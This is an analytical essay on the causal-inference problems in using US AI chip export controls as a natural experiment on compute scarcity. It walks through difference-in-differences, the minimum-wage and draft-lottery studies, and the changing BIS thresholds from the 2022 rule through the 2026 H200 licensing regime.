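# Why US chip export controls make a confounded natural experiment in compute scarcity

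## The controls, the labs and what a natural experiment requires

US export controls on AI chips forbid companies to sell certain advanced processors to buyers in China without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rules in October 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes their goal as slowing Chinese advances in AI. Chinese companies have still released strong models and stayed within months of the best American ones; Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Many writers therefore treat the controls as an accidental experiment on compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Some infer that compute matters little, since labs without the best chips have kept up, while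 others infer from much the same record that the controls are holding China back.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* supports the view that compute matters little. It argues that scarcity fosters innovation and that the controls pushed Chinese companies to invent training methods that use computing power very efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips can no longer be assumed to be AI's chokepoint. By contrast, Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* points to signs of strain, such as the Chinese lab Zhipu capping new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of the earlier daily number after demand overwhelmed its servers. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that American labs also constantly improve efficiency, so a cheaper Chinese model does not by itself show that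 scarcity produced it.

A steady lag would appear if compute mattered little, but also if compute mattered a great deal and the ratio between American and Chinese compute had stayed about the same. The research group Epoch AI "weakly" guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the ratio has stayed about the same. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security gives another reason the lag could hold steady: pushing the frontier takes ever more compute, while matching any fixed level of capability takes less and less, so a lab short of chips can remain a fast follower.

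### The rules, the companies and the unit of account

The legal basis of the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). BIS sets performance thresholds, and exporting a chip above them requires a license. The rules also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest circuits. Washington has tightened the rules several times and has also loosened them at times. The latest tightening, in force since November 19, 2026, targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centers abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls depend on the ability to check who ends up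 using a chip, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud, but do not themselves provide any of these.

Seven Chinese developers figure in most of the debate. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are large internet companies that build models alongside their main business. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax are smaller and mostly younger firms that concentrate on AI. Their founders complain about chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview, cited in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. By Epoch AI's figures, the American lab Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of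 the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and offers a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 followed. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 2,000 of them running at 40 percent of that peak would take about 58 days to reach the R1 estimate. Most of the compute that labs pay for goes to experiments rather than to training the final model, and serving users requires additional compute.

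### One lab, two histories

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two versions of the same history. In an example with invented numbers, Alibaba's best model at the end of 2024 scores 60 on a capability test. If Washington had never restricted chips and everything else up to October 2022 had been the same, its best model would have scored 66. These scores are Alibaba's potential outcomes, written Y(1) with the controls and Y(0) without them. The effect of the controls on Alibaba is Y(1) − Y(0), or −6 points.

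Nobody can observe the 66. It is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same lab without the controls, and a researcher has to estimate it from something else. The usual stand-in is an American lab. If that lab scored 70, the visible gap is 10 points, and it breaks down like this:

60 − 70 = (60 − 66) + (66 − 70)

The first bracket is the effect of the controls. The second is the gap there would have been between the two labs anyway, for example because of a later start or a smaller budget. We can observe only the total, −10, and many other pairs of numbers add up to it. If Alibaba would have reached 75 without the controls, their effect would be −15 and the gap would still be −10.

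An AI Frontiers article uses American labs as a stand-in for Chinese labs without the controls when it assesses AI models. On chipmaking, it does consider what would have happened without the controls, and argues that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would probably have bought many ASML machines and become a far larger producer of AI chips. On models, it cites benchmarks showing that Chinese and American systems are fairly evenly matched, and concludes that the chip controls have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality. That conclusion may be right, but it is about Chinese labs with and without the controls, while the benchmarks compare Chinese labs with American ones.

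A confounder is a cause of the outcome that is also associated with the treatment and so distorts the estimate. For example, Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. According to unnamed people cited by The Business Times, the delay came partly from American labs' better safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and the new chip rule could delay the launch further. Attributing the whole delay to the chip rule would wrongly include the effect of the safeguards. An effect is identified when the available data and the researcher's stated assumptions are consistent with only one value for it. When an effect is not identified, more data of the same kind does not help. A thousand precise measurements of the 10-point gap would still not divide it into its two parts.

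### Difference-in-differences

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that assigns a treatment in a way that resembles random assignment. Many studies of such events use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. The textbook case is David Card and Alan Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, and in neighboring Pennsylvania, which did not. *Minimum Wages and Employment* (2020), a reworking of their data, gives the average number of full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant:

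| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey (wage floor rose) | 20.45 | 21.03 | +0.58 |
| Pennsylvania (no change) | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

A before-and-after comparison of New Jersey alone shows almost no change in employment. In the second survey alone, New Jersey had slightly fewer workers per restaurant than Pennsylvania. Difference-in-differences subtracts Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's, 0.58 − (−2.16), which gives a gain of about 2.7 workers per restaurant.

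That subtraction treats Pennsylvania's decline as the decline New Jersey would have had. The name for this is the parallel trends assumption: without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. In symbols, with the subscript for the period (0 before, 1 after), the bracket for the treatment as above, and A = 1 for the treated group:

E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | A = 1] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | A = 0]

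The groups may start at different levels, as the two states did. A fixed advantage of one group cancels in the subtraction, so parallel trends can hold even where unobserved confounding exists, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out. But anything other than the treatment that changes the gap between the groups from the first survey to the second biases the estimate. No one can check the parallel trends assumption directly because, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains, it involves the treated group's later result without treatment, which nobody observes. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more believable but don't prove it. The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot both date from 2023, after the first rules, so they have no earlier results to compare.

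The parallel trends assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that parallel trends in wages do not imply parallel trends in the logarithm of wages. The same problem arises in AI, where quantities often grow by multiples. Suppose an American lab's largest training run grows from 100 units to 400 while a Chinese lab's grows from 10 to 40. Both have quadrupled, so the difference-in-differences is zero in logarithms, but in the original units it shows the Chinese lab falling short by 270.

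Even the New Jersey study, which had two adjacent states and one dated change in the law, led to a long dispute. In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, David Neumark and William Wascher examined payroll records from 230 restaurants. They found that the standard deviation of employment changes was three times as large in Card and Krueger's telephone survey as in the payrolls. Card and Krueger (1998) replied in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* that the payroll sample showed no difference between the states in the growth of hours once they allowed for how often restaurants reported.

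### What a lottery can separate

The Vietnam draft lottery is a cleaner case. The US government drew lots to decide which birth dates to call up first, so chance set each young man's risk of conscription. *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* (Angrist, 1990) compared the later earnings of men whose lottery numbers made them eligible for the draft with those of men whose numbers did not. Before the lottery, the two groups earned the same. Afterwards, the eligible white men earned less, typically by 2 to 3 percent.

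Eligibility did not fully determine who served, because many eligible men failed the physical examination or were never called, and some men with safe numbers volunteered. Among white men born from 1950 to 1952, eligibility raised the chance of serving by only 10 to 16 percentage points. Angrist therefore estimated the effect of service by dividing eligibility's effect on earnings by its effect on the chance of serving. For men born in 1950, eligibility lowered 1981 earnings by about $488 and raised the chance of serving by 0.159, so service lowered earnings by about $488 / 0.159, or $3,070. Over the cohorts and years he studied, service lowered earnings by roughly 15 percent, several times the effect of eligibility.

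The division is valid only if eligibility affects earnings solely by changing who serves, and it requires a good measure of who served. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2021) credited Angrist and Guido Imbens with working out what such experiments can show when nobody can force people into a program or keep them out of it. Even with a lottery, some men with low numbers enlisted early to get better terms. And when Angrist, Chen and Song (2011) followed the veterans for longer, they found that the earnings penalty had largely gone by the early 1990s.

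### The policy effect and the compute effect

Writers on the chip controls often confuse two effects that the draft study separates. The policy effect is how much the controls changed Chinese AI, through every channel, compared with a world without them. The compute effect is how much a lab's capability changes when it has less compute and its circumstances are otherwise the same. The controls correspond to draft eligibility, and the loss of compute corresponds to military service.

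An official deciding whether to keep the rules needs to know the policy effect, while someone asking how AI progress responds to spending needs to know the compute effect. For example, an investor considering a data center twice the size, or a forecaster considering a drop in funding, wants to know what a change in the amount of compute does when no export rule is involved. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), restricting hardware could slow AI meaningfully if new algorithms need matching growth in compute, but it may do much less if algorithms can advance a long way on limited compute.

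Even a good estimate of the policy effect would not establish the compute effect. Suppose a careful study found that the controls had set a Chinese lab back by three months, and suppose that every halving of compute causes the same delay. If the controls took a fifth of the lab's compute, it lost about a third of a halving, so a full halving would cause a delay of about nine months. If they took four fifths, it lost 2.3 halvings, each causing a delay of about 1.3 months. These two estimates of the compute effect differ sevenfold, and choosing between them requires knowing the dose, meaning how much compute the controls actually took from that lab.

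Knowing how much compute a lab lost is not enough either if the controls also affect the lab in other ways. For example, if the loss of compute delayed the lab by five months, but the controls also led Beijing to subsidize its research staff and the subsidy saved two months, the study would measure a delay of only three months. The comparison with the draft lottery is weakest here, because an export rule aimed at a rival power is likely to provoke responses unrelated to how many chips a lab owns.

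Efficiency gains also make the effect of a chip shortage harder to measure. Researchers often speak of effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. A lab that falls from 100 units of compute to 50 but uses each unit 1.6 times as efficiently has 80 units of effective compute. If the lab found those efficiency gains because it was short of chips, the shortage reduced its effective compute by 20 units, from 100 to 80. If it would have found them anyway, it would have had 160 units without the shortage, so the shortage reduced its effective compute by 80.

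*A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) lists the standard assumptions of the method as no anticipation, no interference between units, consistency (the observed outcome is the potential outcome under the treatment actually received) and parallel trends. A test of the compute effect has to meet these and several more:

1. The controls are one treatment, with the same content for every lab throughout the period.
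2. Scarcity starts on a known date, and no lab changes its behavior beforehand because it expects the rule.
3. The researcher knows how much compute each lab lost, after counting what it rented abroad or bought from smugglers.
4. A comparison group shows what the Chinese labs would have built without the controls.
5. The controls do not alter the progress of that comparison group, for instance by leaving more chips for American buyers.
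6. Nothing else that affects Chinese labs changes at the same time, whether money, Beijing's policy or access to American models.
7. The measure of capability means the same thing for both groups and in every year.
8. The researcher can separate the efficiency gains that scarcity caused from those that would have come anyway.

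## What each rule restricted, and why the rules are not one treatment

The US chip controls are a series of rules based on different properties of a chip. Between October 2022 and January 2026, the US government tightened the controls several times, issued one rule that it never enforced, and loosened them twice. Any single estimate of their effect averages over these changes and is hard to interpret without knowing what each rule allowed.

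### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued a rule requiring a license for chips that met two conditions. The chip had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to reach 4,800. Multiplying by bits puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations and 300 trillion 16-bit operations both come to 4,800. For most applications the bureau adopted a "presumption of denial", which made the rule close to a ban. The chip limits took effect on October 21, but Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers of AI chips, had already received notices in late August restricting some of their sales, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

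The rule includes a condition on data transfer because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links can leave fast processors idle. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives a score of 4,992, which is 4 percent over the performance limit. The A100's links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second, just enough to meet the data-transfer condition. The newer H100 exceeded both limits by a wide margin.

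Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They kept the 16-bit speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800's processing speed was more than three times the limit, but the chip was still legal to export because the rule covered only chips that met both the processing-speed and link-speed conditions.

How much the H800's slower links slowed a Chinese lab's training depended on the lab's software. Suppose a training step on H100s takes 100 milliseconds, with 80 spent calculating and 20 spent moving data between chips. On H800s the transfer takes 45 milliseconds, so the step takes 125 and the lab loses a fifth of its training speed. If the lab's programmers can make the transfers run during the calculation, they fit within its 80 milliseconds, and the step takes the same time on either chip.

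### October 2023: total processing performance

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the condition on links and rewrote the measure of speed, with effect from November 17, 2023. The new measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count this as two operations, so TPP is normally the speed on the data sheet times the bit length. If a chip supports several precisions, its TPP is the highest result among them.

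The speed used to calculate TPP must be for "dense" calculation, in which the chip processes every number. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that assumes a "sparse" mode, in which the chip skips half the numbers because they are zero. The dense speed is half that, about 989 trillion, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, rather than the doubled result the advertised figure would give.

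The rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters. A data center chip needs a full license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from smaller chips. If Nvidia had split the 826-square-millimeter A100 into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still have needed a license because its density would have remained 6.04. Splitting it into four would have avoided the requirement because each chip's TPP would have been 1,248, below the 1,600 minimum.

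Below these limits, the rule set a milder tier for data center chips. It covered chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Sellers could ship these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, unless BIS objected.

The table applies both rules to Nvidia's chips, using the company's data sheets. Speed is in trillions of dense 16-bit operations a second.

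| Chip | Speed | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

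The 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800 because slow links no longer exempted a chip with a high processing speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which the milder tier begins. The tier's other test covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 exceeds that TPP, but its processor measures 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of only 2.9. It therefore needed neither a license nor a notification.

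Between 2022 and 2023, the controls went from slowing the links between chips, as in the H800, to slowing the chips' arithmetic, as in the H20. The slower arithmetic hurt training far more than it hurt some kinds of use. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's processing speed (14 percent according to the analyst Richard Windsor, cited by Mobile World Live), so a training run limited by processing speed would need almost seven times as many H20s as H100s. But the H20's links are as fast as the H100's and its memory is faster, which can matter more for serving users. To answer one user, a chip must read the whole model from memory for each new token, a word or piece of a word. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, the H100's memory allows at most about 48 tokens a second and the H20's about 57. This advantage shrinks when a chip answers many users at once, because processing speed then matters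 more.

The 2023 rule also widened the controls to cover companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained, and extended the license requirement to other countries under a US arms embargo.

### Memory, a worldwide quota and the H20

On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted parts and tools that Chinese companies needed to make their own AI chips: high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in chips like the H100), 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and three types of software. It also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom American companies may not sell controlled goods without a license. The memory rule covered memory sold separately, so Chinese labs could still buy the H20, which comes with its memory already in the package.

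In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended license requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, license applications would have faced a presumption of approval until exports to a country reached a set quota, and a presumption of denial after that. Eighteen allies and partners were exempt. For China and other countries under an arms embargo, the presumption of denial remained regardless of quantity. The rule would have affected Chinese labs mainly by limiting the supply of chips in countries where they might rent them.

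Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting. A researcher who dated the controls from the published regulations would record almost two years of a restriction that the government did not enforce.

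The H20 ban, by contrast, came in a notice on April 9, 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China. As Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 equals or beats the H100 on both measures. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the same restriction covered AMD's MI308.

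Nvidia's accounts indicate the size of this change. For the quarter ending April 27, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The government had told the company that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". By late July, as part of a truce in its trade war with China, Washington was signaling that it might allow the sales, according to another report by Fortune (2025). Few sales followed, and a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2025) puts revenue from H20s sold under the new licenses at only about $50 million.

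### January 2026: the H200 by license

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China if it paid the government a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, the bureau now reviews applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Besides the H200, the chips within these limits include AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the cutoff, and the H100, one of the chips the first rule was written to stop.

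To get a license, the seller still has to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them, and will not exceed half of what it has sold of the same product in the United States. An independent American laboratory also has to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use them remotely. The presumption of denial remains for chips shipped from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad.

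According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the foreign-made chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The tariff adds a restriction on price to the one on quantity. If a seller passed on the whole charge, a lab with a fixed budget could buy a fifth fewer chips.

### How the dose changed

The next table gives the most powerful of these Nvidia chips that a Chinese lab could legally buy after each change, and compares its TPP with the H100's.

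| From | Best chip legally on sale | TPP | Share of H100 | Change in the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limits | H100 | 15,824 | 100% | None yet |
| October 2022 | H800 | 15,824 | 100%, with slower links | Slightly tighter |
| November 2023 | H20 | 2,368 | 15% | Much tighter |
| December 2024 | H20 | 2,368 | 15% | Same for buyers of finished chips, tighter for Chinese chipmakers |
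| April 2025 | None of these | 0 | 0% | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20, if licensed | 2,368 | 15% | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200, if licensed | 15,824 | 100% | Much looser |

Coding the controls as a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in October 2022 treats the last six rows as the same. Suppose a study did this and found that Chinese labs progressed 5 percent more slowly from then until the end of 2026. That figure would combine about a year when the labs could buy chips as fast as the H100, about a year and a half when they could buy H20s, a few months when they could buy neither, half a year when they could buy H20s only under license, and almost a year when they could buy H200s only under license. It might not be accurate for any of those periods, and it would change if the study ended a year earlier.

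Even a variable that followed the table would be a poor measure of how severe the limits were, because the table compares chips with the H100, while the best chips on sale in America kept improving. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the start of 2025, has a TPP of about 36,000. The H20 offered about 7 percent of that, and the H200 offers 44 percent. The October 2023 limits therefore became stricter in relative terms even though their wording stayed the same, and the January 2026 limits will too as American buyers move to Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems.

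The table also shows what the law allowed, not what arrived. Legal restrictions eased sharply in January 2026, but Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center chips in China in its August 2026 outlook and again in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Beijing was part of the reason. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reported a remark by White House adviser David Sacks that China was rejecting the chip. A researcher who estimated Chinese labs' compute from the regulations would expect it to have increased after the January change, and might wrongly conclude from a lack of faster progress that extra compute does not help.

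A researcher who wants only the policy effect can reasonably ignore these differences and count the whole sequence of rules as one treatment. That comparison is well defined because it compares one actual history with one hypothetical one. But a different sequence could have had a different effect, so the estimate would be little help in deciding whether to keep or drop a particular rule, and even less help in estimating the compute effect.

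### Chips and the means of making chips

Most of these rules limit which finished chips Chinese companies can buy. Others limit their ability to produce chips themselves. The October 2022 rule did both. By Wilson Sonsini's summary, it barred American companies from supplying Chinese factories that made any of the following:

- processors at the 16/14-nanometer generation or beyond, or with transistors that are not flat
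- flash memory with 128 layers or more
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or less

In October 2023 BIS issued a companion rule that covered more types of equipment. The December 2024 restrictions on tools and high-bandwidth memory belong in the same group.

A third group of rules concerns Chinese designers who have their chips made abroad. Since 2022 the limits on AI chips have also covered chips made by foreign factories that use American technology, which in practice include the leading factories in Taiwan. Under a January 2025 rule, these factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data center chip unless its designer is approved or other evidence shows it is not.

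These limits affect labs in different ways. A ban on buying H100s reduces the compute a lab can add as soon as it cannot get the chips elsewhere. A ban on chipmaking tools affects a lab indirectly, to the extent that the lab would have bought chips that Chinese factories now cannot make.

The chip limits and tool limits also strengthen each other. In an invented example, a lab wants 100 units of compute and the chip limits take away 60. Chinese factories could replace 40 of those units with unrestricted tools, but only 10 under the tool limits.

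| | Chinese factories can buy tools | Chinese factories cannot buy tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lab can buy American chips | 100 | 100 |
| Lab cannot buy the best American chips | 80 | 50 |

The lab loses 20 units under the chip limits alone, none under the tool limits alone, and 50 under both. The extra 30 units result from the combination, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide them between the two policies. Measuring all four cells of the table would require periods or places with only one kind of limit. BIS introduced both in the same document in October 2022, so in China we can observe only the top left cell, with neither limit, and the bottom right cell, with both.

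### Why successive rules do not help

A series of dated changes could offer several experiments instead of one if each change were the same treatment. Economists use repeated changes this way in a design called staggered adoption, in which different units receive the same treatment at different dates. American states, for example, introduced unilateral divorce in different years, so a researcher can compare the states that have just changed their law with those that have not yet done so.

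Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* that the usual regression on such data estimates a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups and two periods. Some of these compare newly treated units with untreated ones, which is what the researcher wants. Others use units treated earlier as the comparison group, and those can mislead when effects grow over time.

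Suppose a law puts some outcome 2 points below its original level in the first year and 4 points below it in the second, and nothing else changes. One state adopts the law in year 1 and another in year 2. Between those years, the outcome falls by 2 points in both states, from 0 to −2 in the late state and from −2 to −4 in the early one. Difference-in-differences with the early state as the comparison gives −2 − (−2) = 0, so the law seems to have had no effect in the late state.

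Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid such comparisons by estimating a separate effect for each group and date:

ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(0) | G = g]

Here G is the date a unit first receives the treatment. ATT(g, t) is the average effect at time t on the units first treated at time g. Its estimate is the change in those units since just before g, minus the change over the same period in units still untreated at t.

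The chip controls provide almost none of the variation this method needs. Every Chinese lab that existed in October 2022 came under the rule on the same day, so g takes only one value and no Chinese lab can serve as a not-yet-treated comparison. American labs are the obvious untreated units, but they would have been available for comparison even if there had been only one rule. The later revisions add dates but no groups.

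The method cannot separate the effects of successive revisions either. Suppose American labs were a perfect comparison, and the comparison showed that the controls had set Chinese labs back 6 points by the end of 2024. The October 2022 rule might have caused 5 of those points, with its effect building up slowly, and the October 2023 rule 1. The split could equally have been 1 and 5. Telling these cases apart would require labs that faced the first rule but not the second, and there were none. The method also assumes that treated units stay treated, but the government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and began to reverse that restriction within four months.

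Entity List decisions are a partial exception, because they single out individual companies. BIS listed Z.AI in January 2025 but left off several of its competitors. Z.AI already faced the same limits on advanced chips as everyone else in China, though, so the listing would show at most the effect of the extra restrictions. BIS also did not choose the company at random. It said that Z.AI's AI research had helped modernize China's military, and a lab chosen for that reason may differ from its rivals in ways that also affect its progress.

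A more promising source of variation is that one rule can affect two labs differently. A lab that had planned to buy thousands of H800s in 2024 lost more from the October 2023 rule than one that had planned to use Chinese chips. Comparing the two could give some evidence of the effect of compute, but it would require knowing their plans and assuming that labs with such different plans would otherwise have progressed at the same rate.

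### When progress helps to set the policy

Difference-in-differences also requires the treatment's timing to be unrelated to how the outcome was about to change. New Jersey would have been a poor test of the minimum wage if its legislators had raised the wage because they expected fast-food employment to grow quickly. Economists call a policy endogenous when the outcome they are studying, or something that predicts it, helps determine the policy.

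The October 2023 rule is endogenous by BIS's own account. The agency wrote that it had continued to study how well the controls worked and had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It added the density test to prevent technical workarounds. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The H20 was later restricted, as the H800 had been. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes the H20 as a product Nvidia had explicitly designed to comply with the earlier limits. Officials present such revisions as part of the policy. When the rules eased in January 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

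Feedback from Chinese progress to US rules can make an effective policy look useless or even helpful to China. Suppose that without a new restriction, Chinese labs would gain 12 points on some test in a year of rapid progress and 6 in a slow year, and that a tighter rule reduces either gain by 3 points. If Washington tightens only in years of rapid progress, the labs gain 12 − 3 = 9 points in those years and 6 in the others. Comparing the two groups of years would suggest that tightening adds 3 points, even though it removes 3.

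The bias can also go the other way. Suppose Washington tightens the controls after an unusually strong Chinese release, and such releases come from a lucky run of ideas that would have ended anyway. The labs gain 12 points in the year before the new rule and 6 in the year after it. The rule would appear to have halved their progress even if it had no effect. Without knowing which pattern fits better, a researcher cannot tell whether the simple estimate is too high or too low.

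The January 2026 rule caps a product's sales to China at half of its sales in the United States, so the more of it American customers buy, the more Chinese labs may buy. Because American labs are the usual comparison group, their purchases directly affect the size of the treatment.

Endogeneity is hard to correct for in the chip controls because some of what moved the policy is secret. BIS says it drew on the intelligence community as well as on public reports and comments. If officials had reacted only to things researchers can also see, such as published models and the chips on the market, a study could compare periods in which officials saw the same signs but made different decisions. Even then, there would be too few decisions to compare.

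Not every rule change followed Chinese progress in AI. The US allowed H20 sales to China again in the summer of 2025 as part of a trade truce, and a change made for trade reasons might be closer to random from a lab's point of view. But a truce also changes other things for Chinese companies, and this one led to few H20 sales in the following months.

The October 2022 rule is closer to a natural experiment. BIS issued it almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and justified it by China's supercomputers, weapons programs, surveillance and stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The rule was a response to China's ambitions, but hardly to the performance of its chatbots. But it still allowed sales of the H800. The large cut in the speed of chips Chinese labs could buy came a year later, with a rule that BIS wrote because the first one had been too permissive.

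## When scarcity begins: delays, anticipation and stockpiles

The October 2023 rule was the first to cut deeply into what Chinese labs could buy, but they could keep using the chips they already owned. The date it began to hold back their models depends on how long a lab needs to turn chips into a model, and on how many chips the labs bought early because they expected the rule. A researcher who ignores either factor may look for the effect in the wrong year, or find one with the wrong sign.

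### From a rule to a weaker model

Sales usually stop quickly. The US government's notice to Nvidia on August 26, 2022, which covered the A100 and H100, took effect immediately, according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). In October 2023 the government told Nvidia that new limits applied at once, more than three weeks before the rule's official date (Fortune, 2023). When limits apply immediately, buyers lose any orders that have not shipped. A grace period lets deliveries continue, and the December 2024 memory rule allowed about a month.

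A chip ban takes roughly one to two and a half years to result in a weaker model. Buying and installing a batch of chips takes roughly 6 to 12 months, so the shortage reaches the lab's data centers after a delay, starting with the one the lab would have filled next. Developing and training a model on those chips takes roughly another 6 to 18 months.

Meanwhile, the Chinese lab's existing clusters age. A new generation of chips takes two to three years on average to develop and reach users, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). Until the next generation arrives, American rivals are buying much the same chips that the Chinese lab already has.

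A lab short of compute can also protect its models by cutting back on the service it gives users. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, estimate that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute for deployment, or running models for users. If a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for deployment and 30 for research and training, it can lose 20 units without touching research by cutting deployment to 50. Signs of a shortage may therefore appear in the service first. DeepSeek stopped accepting new users for a time in early 2025. The company blamed cyberattacks, but *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a lack of computing capacity far more likely. OpenAI, which faces no export ban, also had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it lacked chips, so an overloaded service is, on its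 own, weak evidence that export controls caused a shortage.

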